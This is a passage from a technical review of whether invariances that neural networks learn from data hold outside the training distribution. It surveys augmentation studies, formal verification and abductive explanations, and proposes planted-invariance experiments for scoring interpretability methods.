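Kvinge and colleagues obtained better results with convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits. They compared these with untrained networks and with networks that have layers designed to respect eight rotations. The test images included noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from the Omniglot dataset, and greyscale photographs from CIFAR10.

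They measured how far rotating an image moves its features in the layer before the final classifier, then divided this by the average distance between the features of different images. The division is needed because the scale of the features is arbitrary. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 makes every distance ten times as large but leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

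By this measure, the trained networks were far more invariant on unfamiliar images than the untrained ones, and came close to the specially designed ones. Kvinge and colleagues based their finding of mild transfer on this measure. But when they compared output probabilities instead of features, the untrained networks were the most invariant by a wide margin, followed by the designed networks and then the trained ones. They suspect that the untrained networks scored highest because their output hardly changes with the input.

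Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, report the strongest transfer. They trained an autoencoder that splits each image into ten numbers describing the object and a separate rotation angle. Its decoder receives both, so the ten numbers don't need to contain the angle. After training it on the digits 0 to 4, they used the cosine similarity between two images' ten numbers to judge whether images of the digits 5 to 9 showed the same object. This worked well, as it did when they trained on digits and tested on clothes, trained on clothes and tested on digits, and trained on some people's faces and tested on others'.

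However, the test is lenient. The matching pairs were an image and its rotated copy, while the other pairs showed objects of different classes. If rotated copies always had a similarity of 0.9 and different objects 0.5, the score would be perfect, even though each rotation would turn the description by about 26 degrees. A classifier that used these descriptions could still change its answer when an image is rotated.

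| Study | Network | New images | What it compares | Does the invariance carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* | Fully connected | Clothes | Predictions | No |
| *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* | Fully connected | Digits blended with clothes | Output probabilities | Not from augmentation alone |
| Kvinge and colleagues | Convolutional | Altered digits, characters, photographs | Features, relative to their spread | Mildly |
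| Gupta and colleagues | Autoencoder with a separate angle | New digits, clothes, faces | Whether rotated copies are more alike than different objects | Yes |

The choice of new images can't explain the whole disagreement, since three of the four studies went from digits to clothes and only one of them found good transfer. Architecture and measure are more likely causes. The two studies with negative results used fully connected networks and compared outputs directly, whereas the two with positive results used other architectures and compared internal features relative to other images. Kvinge and colleagues' results show that changing the measure alone can reverse the ranking of the same networks. But no study varied architecture and measure separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Comparisons of outputs are better evidence of whether a model's answers will change.

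All four studies used small networks and mostly tiny images. The studies show that a learned invariance can fail on new inputs, but they don't give a failure rate for current models. The 270 bracket networks from 2025 were also small, and only some of them stayed invariant to order on new strings.

### When an invariance has to extend

A theorem identifies some invariances that must hold for every input. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, write L(D, w) for the output that a learning algorithm gives for the input w after training on the dataset D. For a transformation τ, they assume that

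- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming both the training data and the new input makes no difference;
- τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the dataset as it was.

The proof takes two lines:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)), by the second assumption,

L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), by the first.

The trained model therefore treats w and τ(w) alike, however little w resembles the data.

Suppose an algorithm learns to rate two-letter words, and every training word is a doubled letter, such as AA or GG. Let τ reverse the letters of a word. Each training word is its own reversal, so τ doesn't change the dataset. If the algorithm treats both positions the same way, it must give AG and GA the same rating.

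The theorem can also force an unwanted invariance. People who learn that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones will mostly judge YY to be good and YZ bad. But if τ swaps Y and Z in the second position, the dataset again doesn't change, because no training word contains either letter, so the algorithm must rate YY and YZ equally.

The weights of a network show why. With *one-hot* encoding, each position in the word has 26 inputs, one per letter, and only the input for the letter that occurs there is 1. The inputs for a Y or a Z in second position are 0 for every training word, so fitting the data leaves their weights unchanged. If these weights start at zero, the network gives YY and YZ the same rating. If they start at random values, the ratings can differ, but either is equally likely to be higher. For random starts, Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove only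 that the two ratings have the same probability distribution.

The result also depends on the encoding. For networks trained by gradient descent, the proof requires that τ preserve lengths and angles between encoded inputs. Swapping two one-hot letters preserves both. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also encoded each letter as three active bits out of 26, so that Y and Z may share bits with letters seen in training. They trained networks on the words AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, 40 times for each encoding. With one-hot letters, the ratings of YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no discernible pattern. With the three-bit encoding, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY.

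The theorem also applies to the three-model example, where all the data have x2 = 0, so reversing the sign of x2 leaves the data unchanged. A symmetric algorithm with no randomness must therefore return a model with f(x1, x2) = f(x1, −x2). This rules out Model B, x1 + 5·x2, and Model C, x1 + ReLU(x2 − 2), but not x1 + ReLU(|x2| − 2), which also depends on x2 far from the data. With random starting weights, the algorithm could return Model B, but it would be equally likely to return the mirror image, x1 − 5·x2.

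### Averages over many networks

The average of Model B and its mirror image is x1, which is Model A. An *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks, can therefore have an invariance that no single network in it has.

Full augmentation makes the theorem apply to rotations, because a dataset with all four orientations of every image stays the same under a quarter turn. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that, with full augmentation, ensembles of infinitely wide networks are equivariant for every input and at every stage of training. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way, and invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that infinite width is unnecessary and extends the result to random augmentation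 and many architectures.

These guarantees apply only to the average over random starts, so a single network may still break the symmetry, particularly outside the training distribution. This is compatible with the results for digits and clothes, where individual networks were unsteady on clothes and differed from one start to the next. Averaging a small ensemble reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. For example, if the coefficient of x2 is 5 or −5 at random, the average coefficient of 25 models still has a typical size of 1.

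### Augmentation, penalties and built-in invariance in linear networks

A single model does inherit the symmetry if training has one best solution and finds it. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* proves this for linear models with a strictly convex loss, where the midpoint between two equally good solutions is better than either. Suppose that a model returns w1·x1 + w2·x2, and that the training data contain each input together with a copy in which x1 and x2 are swapped. The weights (w1, w2) and (w2, w1) then have the same loss. If w1 and w2 differed, the midpoint between these two solutions would have a lower loss, so the best solution has w1 = w2, and swapping x1 and x2 does not change its output for any possible input.

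Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, analyse networks that multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with a narrow layer in between. The whole network amounts to one matrix W, but the narrow layer restricts which matrices are possible, so the simple midpoint argument no longer works. If R is the matrix of a quarter turn and G = I − R, the network is invariant exactly when WG = 0. They compare three ways of getting there with a squared-error loss:

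- Full augmentation has the same best solution as building in the condition WG = 0.
- A penalty λ‖WG‖² has a best solution that approaches the built-in one as λ grows. For any finite λ, it generally falls short of exact invariance.
- In all three cases, the only other stationary points are saddles, so there is no second-best minimum in which training could get stuck.

The experiment used 1,000 MNIST images, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and their rotations. Under augmentation, the part of W that violates the invariance first grew and then fell towards zero, so a network stopped early would have been less invariant. With a penalty, that part stayed above zero. Augmentation needed four times as many training examples and about four times as many parameters as building the invariance in.

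The proof assumes that the inputs vary in every direction. If the four corner pixels are black in every image, a network with unequal weights on those pixels would fit the augmented data as well as one with equal weights, but its output would change when an image with one bright corner is rotated by a quarter turn.

Duan and Montúfar also note that the three approaches generally have different best solutions when the networks are nonlinear or the loss is not squared error. In their tests with small nonlinear networks, augmentation and built-in invariance reached similar losses late in training, but this doesn't establish that the resulting networks behave alike on new inputs. Learning the invariance from data was also harder for more expressive models.

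### Symmetries the data never show

Augmentation requires someone to supply the transformed examples. In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) ask when a network may assume an invariance without such examples in its training data. Ordinary training does not determine whether the network will be invariant on unseen inputs. Their method instead requires the network to be invariant to every transformation on a given list unless the training data contradict that invariance.

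This rests on Mouli and Ribeiro's assumption that people who build datasets vary what matters to the task and may leave the rest constant. Under this assumption, if all the photographs in a dataset are upright, that is evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label. The assumption is plausible for a carefully designed dataset, but a hospital with only one scanner can't vary the scanner, even if it matters to the task.

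They also need a condition on how the transformations combine. They want to answer a counterfactual question, whether the output would have been the same if an irrelevant transformation had been different when the image came about. Suppose that reflecting an image top to bottom (F) is irrelevant but a quarter turn (R) matters. Reflecting an image x and then turning it gives RFx, and without the reflection the result would have been Rx. Since RF = F′R, where F′ is a left-right reflection, the two results differ by F′, not F, so a network that ignores F may still treat them differently.

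The problem disappears if ghg⁻¹ is irrelevant for every relevant transformation g and every irrelevant transformation h. The irrelevant transformations then form what group theory calls a *normal subgroup*. If rotations are irrelevant and the reflection matters, the condition holds, because FRF⁻¹ is a quarter turn in the other direction, which is also a rotation. Mouli and Ribeiro prove that ordinary invariance is enough to answer the counterfactual question when this condition holds.

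Their method divides the possible first-layer weights by which transformations they are invariant to, and uses the less invariant ones only if accuracy would otherwise suffer. In the image tests, a network had to identify a digit and the relevant transformations applied to it. Only the test images also had irrelevant transformations, which were random. The next table gives the percentage accuracy, first for 3s and 4s and then for all digits.

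| Irrelevant transformations | Ordinary network | Invariant to everything on the list | Mouli and Ribeiro's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 / 89 | 16 / 16 | 94 / 91 |
| Colour changes | 15 / 5 | 50 / 48 | 94 / 89 |
| Rotations and reflections | 55 / 26 | 32 / 44 | 96 / 63 |
| All of these | 50 / 11 | 97 / 68 | 95 / 65 |

The ordinary networks failed whenever the test required an invariance that the data had not shown, and the fully invariant networks failed when one of the listed transformations mattered. The new method did well in both cases, but Mouli and Ribeiro designed the tasks so that their assumptions were true. If a dataset lacks variation for a reason those assumptions don't cover, the method will impose an unwanted invariance. It also considers only the transformations that someone has listed.

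### What an auditor may infer

Suppose an auditor turns each of 10,000 X-rays by 90 degrees and the model's diagnosis never changes. If the X-rays are an independent random sample, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 X-rays from the same source would get a different diagnosis when turned (the usual bound for zero failures in n trials is 3/n). This bound doesn't cover X-rays from a new scanner. For those, the experiments above justify treating the invariance as a hypothesis, and she should be less confident in it the more the new images differ from the old.

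Knowing how the developers trained the model helps her judge that hypothesis. If they used only upright X-rays, she has no explanation for the invariance and little reason to expect it elsewhere. If they added all four orientations, a large ensemble should be close to invariant on the new images too, but a single network may not be. A strong penalty gives her more reason for confidence, though she should check that the model still reacts to signs of disease in the new images.

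Knowing a model's architecture can be enough to determine whether its invariance to a given transformation holds for new inputs. Averaging the model's outputs over all four quarter turns of an image guarantees invariance to quarter turns for every input. Averaging over a random sample of rotations does not guarantee this, and layers designed for 45-degree rotations may be only approximately symmetric, because rotating a pixel grid by 45 degrees requires interpolation.

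Anyone using an explanation also needs to know which part of the system it describes. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, networks trained with averaging over sampled rotations came to depend on the averaging, and their individual outputs, before averaging, became less accurate as training went on. An explanation of such a network without the averaging could miss an invariance that the complete system has.

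## What would settle the question

An architecture guarantees only the invariances that its designers built in. On the strictest view, researchers must prove any other invariance from the trained weights, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs exist, but so far mostly for small models or small regions of the input space. Beyond those limits, researchers need to test explanations in an experiment where they already know the right answer.

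### Proof by intervals

The simplest proofs work by giving each feature a range instead of a single value and calculating which values could result at each step. In Model C, x1 + ReLU(x2 − 2), if x2 lies between −2 and 2, then x2 − 2 lies between −4 and 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the model's output is exactly x1. This proves that the output does not depend on x2 anywhere in that range, and the same proof works with no lower limit on x2.

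If x2 ranges from −2 to 4, then x2 − 2 lies between −4 and 2, and the ReLU can return anything from 0 to 2. The output can then be anything from x1 to x1 + 2, so the proof of invariance fails.

The interval calculation fails here because the claim is false, but it can also fail on true claims. For example, the formula x1 + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2) always equals x1. With x2 between −2 and 4, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 4. The interval calculation treats the two terms as unrelated, so it allows their difference to be anything from −4 to 4. Better verifiers keep track of how each value depends on the inputs and split the range where a ReLU switches on. When x2 is below 0, both terms are 0, and when it is above 0, both equal x2, so the difference is 0 in either half. Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so 50 ReLUs can lead to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

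A claim of the form f(Tx) = f(x) compares two runs of the same network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's old format for stating properties could not express such comparisons, but a format released in 2026 can. They also explain that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a verifier and the network's own software can disagree about an input very close to a boundary. A practical claim of invariance should therefore state that |f(Tx) − f(x)| ≤ τ for some small tolerance τ.

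### The size of the models and of the regions

The networks in the previous year's competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers gave the tools networks of these sizes, but a tool could run out of time without proving anything. Many of the properties covered only small changes to one input. For the vision Transformers, which had at most 76,000 parameters, each pixel value could change by only 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

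Proofs over wide regions are easier when a network has few inputs, and one benchmark uses this to cover realistic images. It joins a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft to a generator that produces the controller's camera images. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. A proof over ranges of these inputs covers every image that the generator produces from those ranges, even though nobody could describe the images pixel by pixel. The proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce, and sampling with a diffusion model has the same limit.

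In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) were able to work with larger language models by proving statements about attention heads instead of the whole output. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues allowed every number in the token embeddings to shift by up to 0.0005 and asked whether each head would still attend most to the same token. They could certify this on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

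These neighbourhoods are too small to contain any other text. By their calibration, even a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token. They also applied the method to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) and certified 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. For layers after the first, however, the certificates depend on a sampled estimate of the error plus a safety margin, which is weaker than a proof.

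### Features that fix the answer

An *abductive explanation* is a set of features that fixes the model's answer whatever the other features do. For an input v and a set of features S, it requires that

M(x) = M(v) for every x in the domain with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in S,

and that no smaller part of S would be enough. This is a statement about an invariance, because it guarantees that every input sharing those features with v gets the same answer.

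Suppose a classifier labels an input "low" when a model's output is below 0.8, and let x1 range from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 4. At (0.5, 0), the abductive explanation for Model A is {x1}, since fixing x1 at 0.5 keeps the output at 0.5. For Model C it is {x1, x2}, because with x1 fixed the output can still rise to 2.5. Abductive explanations can therefore distinguish two models that behave identically on the data. But if x2 ranges only from 0 to 2, both models have the explanation {x1}, so the result depends on the domain the analyst chooses.

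To find such a set, an algorithm frees features one at a time, each time using a verifier to check whether the model's output can now change. Testing each feature alone and freeing all those that pass can fail. If a model outputs "yes" exactly when x1 or x2 equals 1, then at (1, 1) varying either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but varying both can change it.

The definition can cover the whole input space, but methods for neural networks usually settle for a small neighbourhood. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, for instance, a paper from 2025, defines sufficiency within a fixed radius of the input. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. For a convolutional MNIST network, fixing an average of 114 of the 784 pixels was enough to guarantee the label. The network's label is therefore provably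 invariant to all the other pixels together, but only for changes of up to 0.05. Turning one of those pixels from black to white could still change it. They also produced explanations for a small residual network trained on CIFAR10, and they report that such an architecture had none before.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain predictions in terms of concepts instead of pixels. They look for a smallest set of concepts for which erasing any combination of the others from the model's internal representation of the image doesn't change the prediction. For one picture of a ship, one such set contained only "harbour".

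This guarantee covers much less than its pixel version. It applies only to the erasure patterns of a single image. With 300 concepts there are still 2^300 patterns, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction into a different one. Under that assumption, a single test with all the other concepts erased shows whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the prediction. They give experimental evidence for the assumption but no proof. The result also depends on the erasure method. For images of cars, one method produced an average of 548 sufficient sets per image and another produced 92. The concept vectors come from CLIP through a linear map fitted to training images, so they depend on data in the same way as SING's translator.

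### Proofs from an account of the mechanism

Verifiers check a network's arithmetic without using information about its purpose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's mechanism makes a proof of its performance shorter. They trained 151 one-layer Transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run a network on all of them. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

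In these networks, the attention head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain simple versions of a sequence, it must also be right on the sequence itself. For (5, 12, 40, 7), these include (5, 5, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7), which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other. There are far fewer simple sequences than full ones, so the proof took about four million times less computation than running every input. It guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

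The proof uses the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false. By contrast, a simplified model of the kind Friedman and colleagues studied can mislead an analyst without warning.

A bound on accuracy also gives a bound on invariance. The largest of four numbers doesn't depend on their order, so if the network is right both before and after a reordering, its answer hasn't changed. The network is wrong on at most 4.7 per cent of all inputs, and the same limit applies after the reordering, so at least 90.6 per cent of inputs must keep their answer. The proof doesn't identify the exceptions, so it supports the claim that the invariance holds on most inputs, but not the strict claim that it holds on all of them.

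Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, around 70 per cent or less, and some guaranteed almost nothing. Each approximation leaves a small error, and the bound has to allow for the errors combining in the worst way unless someone can explain why they don't. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the approach to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, another task with a finite list of inputs.

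*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as bounding accuracy over a given data distribution. Gross and colleagues gave every possible input equal weight, so their bound covers the whole input space. The goal in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is instead to prove that a language model has a low loss on its training dataset, which would not cover any other text. The paper replaces the handmade explanation with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers at once. On a model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within single layers of one type but not for the whole model, and the paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

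| Guarantee | What it covers | Models reached |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | Every input | Any size |
| Interval and related bounds | A stated region, often a small box | Up to 138 million parameters attempted |
| Certified attention patterns | Tiny shifts of the embeddings of one text | GPT-2 medium, partly by sampled estimates |
| Abductive explanations, pixels | A small box around one image | A small residual network on CIFAR10 |
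| Abductive explanations, concepts | Erasures of concepts from one image, under an assumption | CLIP, ResNet18, VGG19 |
| Proof from a mechanism, four numbers | The average over every possible input | About 8,300 weights |
| Proof from a crosscoder | A dataset | Single layers of a model with 33 million parameters |

### Planting invariances

Proofs don't yet cover large models over wide regions of input, so settling the remaining disagreements would take an experiment. Researchers could build models whose invariances they know, give an explanation method only part of that knowledge, and compare its results with the models' actual invariances.

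One test uses images of digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's brightness b lies between 0 and 0.3 in the observed data but can go up to 1. A classifier first blanks out the patch, so it can't react to the patch. The researchers then change the logit for "8" by adding a term that depends on b and a large number k.

| Added term | Where the model ignores the patch |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everywhere |
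| k·ReLU(b − 0.7) | Up to 0.7 |
| k·ReLU(b − 0.4) | Up to 0.4 |
| k·min(b, 0.4) | Only from 0.4 upwards |
| k·b | Nowhere |

The models with the terms 0, k·ReLU(b − 0.7) and k·ReLU(b − 0.4) have identical outputs and gradients on the data, but the first is invariant to b everywhere, while the invariance ends at b = 0.7 in the second and b = 0.4 in the third. The models with k·min(b, 0.4) and k·b also agree with each other on the data. The model with k·min(b, 0.4) becomes invariant to b only outside the observed region. An invariance also began outside the observed region in the bracket networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol.

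The right answers are known by construction, so the classifier can be far too large for any verifier to handle. But anyone who reads the weights would notice the added term. The researchers should therefore also train ordinary networks to imitate the planted models over the full range of b. In these networks, the dependence would be hidden among the other weights, but the imitation would be imperfect, so the researchers would have to measure where each invariance ends.

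A further group of networks should learn from the observed data alone, with nothing planted. Hand-built models behave arbitrarily outside the data, but training may favour some kinds of behaviour there over others. Only this group can show whether training does so, and whether explanations can make use of that tendency.

Each explanation method gets the observed data and one of four levels of access: outputs on the data, gradients on the data, a fixed number of queries elsewhere, or the weights. Activations on the data could form a separate condition. The researchers withhold the rest of the input space, including brighter patches, digits in new styles and images of static.

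### Committing to claims and scoring them

Before seeing any results, the people using each method write down claims that a computer can check, such as "for every digit image, changing b between 0 and 0.6 moves no logit by more than 0.01". They also state how confident they are. Otherwise, an analyst could interpret a heat map to fit the results after seeing them.

Three scores then measure different things:

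- *Hits*: the share of the planted invariances that the claims cover.
- *False claims*: the share of claims that some withheld input violates.
- *Boundary error*: the distance between the claimed and the true end of the invariance.

If the invariance ends at 0.7, a claim that it extends to 0.6 is true but cautious. A claim that it extends to 0.9 has a boundary error of 0.2 but is false for brightnesses well above 0.7. The researchers should therefore report errors in the two directions separately. Neither the number of false claims nor the number of planted invariances found is enough alone, because a method could avoid false claims by making none, or find every planted invariance by always claiming complete invariance.

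The verification competition's scoring is a precedent for how heavily to penalise false claims. A correct result earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores 0. A tool that is right with probability p scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average when it answers, so answering beats "unknown" only if p is above 93.75 per cent. An auditor who relies on claimed invariances might want a similarly strict rule.

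The model with built-in invariance is the positive control. If a search finds a violation larger than the tolerance in this model, either the search or the model's construction is faulty. If a method with full access to the weights can't detect this invariance, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

Models that agree on the data provide the negative control. Suppose that a third of the planted models have each of the terms 0, k·ReLU(b − 0.7) and k·ReLU(b − 0.4), assigned at random. A method that sees only outputs and gradients on the data can't do better than to give each model a probability of 1/3 of being invariant everywhere. The average squared error of that forecast is

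⅓·(⅔)² + ⅔·(⅓)² = 2/9, or about 0.22.

A clearly lower error over many models would mean that information had leaked, for example through the order of the files. For networks that learned only from the observed data, the same result would be a discovery, provided the researchers had ruled out such leaks.

### What 3,000 random tests can show

For networks without a planted formula, the right answers have to come from tests. Suppose that an invariance fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution. The probability that n independent tests all miss the failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the bound used earlier for the rotated X-rays:

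p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A single violation would raise that limit to about 0.16 per cent and refute the claim that the invariance holds for every input.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. The model whose invariance ends at 0.7 would pass any number of tests with b between 0 and 0.3. If b were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, about 900 of 3,000 tests would have a patch brighter than 0.7.

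Wide sampling can still miss a response that requires several conditions at once. Suppose an image has 20 patches, each bright or dark with equal probability, and the model reacts only if all of them are bright. This happens in about one in a million images, so 3,000 random tests have a roughly 0.3 per cent chance of including such a case. The bound of 0.1 per cent is correct for random inputs, and far above the true rate, but an attacker who knows the trigger can set all 20 patches at will. Researchers should therefore run both random tests and a directed search for violations, and report the results separately.

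SobolBox, a tool in the verification competition, shows how easily these two kinds of evidence can be confused. It samples a network's inputs, refines the most extreme results and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer calls that answer "high-confidence but unsound", meaning it can be wrong.

### Existing tests that come close

Nicolson and colleagues tested concept vectors on Elements, a dataset of generated shapes. Elements already has much of what the experiment needs, because its users control both the images and the rules that define the classes. Its designers wanted to know whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept, and how it represents concepts that occur together. Existing datasets were less suitable. One consists of photographs with objects pasted into them, which makes the true relation between concepts and classes hard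 to establish, and another uses three-dimensional shapes that take too long to render.

But Elements fixes only which answers are correct, and a network may learn a different rule. Even if colour is irrelevant to a class, the network may still react to colour in combinations it never saw. The published tests also didn't use explanations to predict a network's behaviour in a withheld region, but one of them could be changed slightly to do so. In the version where only triangles can be red, red squares lie outside the data. Before seeing any, analysts could predict from an explanation whether turning a square red will change the network's output. They could then generate as many red squares as they need to check the prediction.

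Crabbé and van der Schaar's *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* tests explanations of models with a known symmetry. If a model treats an image and its shifted copy alike, the explanation should either stay the same or shift with the image. The tests measure how closely explanations follow this rule.

The invariance test is a useful check for faults, but it starts from a known invariance, whereas an auditor in the experiment proposed here would have to infer the invariance from the explanation. An explanation that is identical for every input would pass the test and reveal nothing. A concept-based explanation also passes automatically whenever it is computed from an internal representation that is itself invariant. To show that explanations are informative, the test would need to include models that lack the symmetry but agree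 with the symmetric ones on the data, and analysts would have to tell them apart from their explanations.

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer in this respect, but it had no invariances with a known boundary, and the researchers knew the competing rules in advance. The coloured digits used by Rousselot and colleagues do have known equivalence classes, but the method could query the model freely, so the test doesn't show what explanations can achieve when limited to the observed data.

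### Results that would favour each view

The sceptical view predicts that methods limited to the observed data will do no better than chance on any group of models. For the hand-built models this follows from logic, so the prediction has to be tested on the networks that learned from the observed data alone. Researchers could form 60 pairs of such networks, with only one network in each pair keeping a certain invariance outside the familiar inputs. Both networks would give the same labels on familiar inputs but differ in their activations, which a method could use to tell them apart. Guessing would identify the right network in 39 or more of the 60 pairs less than 2 per cent of the time. If a method reached 39, that would therefore be evidence against the sceptical view and suggest that a network's internals on familiar data can predict its behaviour elsewhere.

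One success of this kind could still depend on details of the training. The evidence would be much stronger if the method stayed accurate on networks with new architectures and training settings, especially since experiments have produced such different results on whether learned invariances carry over. The method should also beat a forecast based on the training settings alone. In the bracket experiment, that kind of forecast did better than one based on attention patterns when the settings were familiar.

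Those who favour queries should expect more hits and smaller boundary errors as the number of queries grows. This is easy for the patch, because once a query at b = 1 has revealed a violation, seven more can locate a single threshold between 0.3 and 1 to within about 0.005 by halving the remaining range each time. It is harder, and more relevant, to test a method without information that the patch matters. If methods found planted invariances only after someone had named the transformation, they would be useful for checking suspicions but not for discovering what a model ignores.

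The case for requiring proof would be stronger if claims based on sampling or search often passed thousands of tests and then failed against a determined attacker or a verifier. It would be somewhat weaker in practice if such claims almost never failed, even for models with deliberately hidden triggers. Researchers would also have to count how often a verifier can't decide, because one that never certifies a false claim could still return "unknown" for nearly every wide region of inputs.

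To test Freiesleben and König's objection to explanations based on unnatural inputs, researchers would need to score an explanation's predictions on new natural inputs separately from its predictions on static. The objection would weaken if invariances found with unnatural inputs also predicted how the model treats digits in a new style. If they predicted only how it treats other unnatural inputs, they would be useful mainly for defending against attacks.
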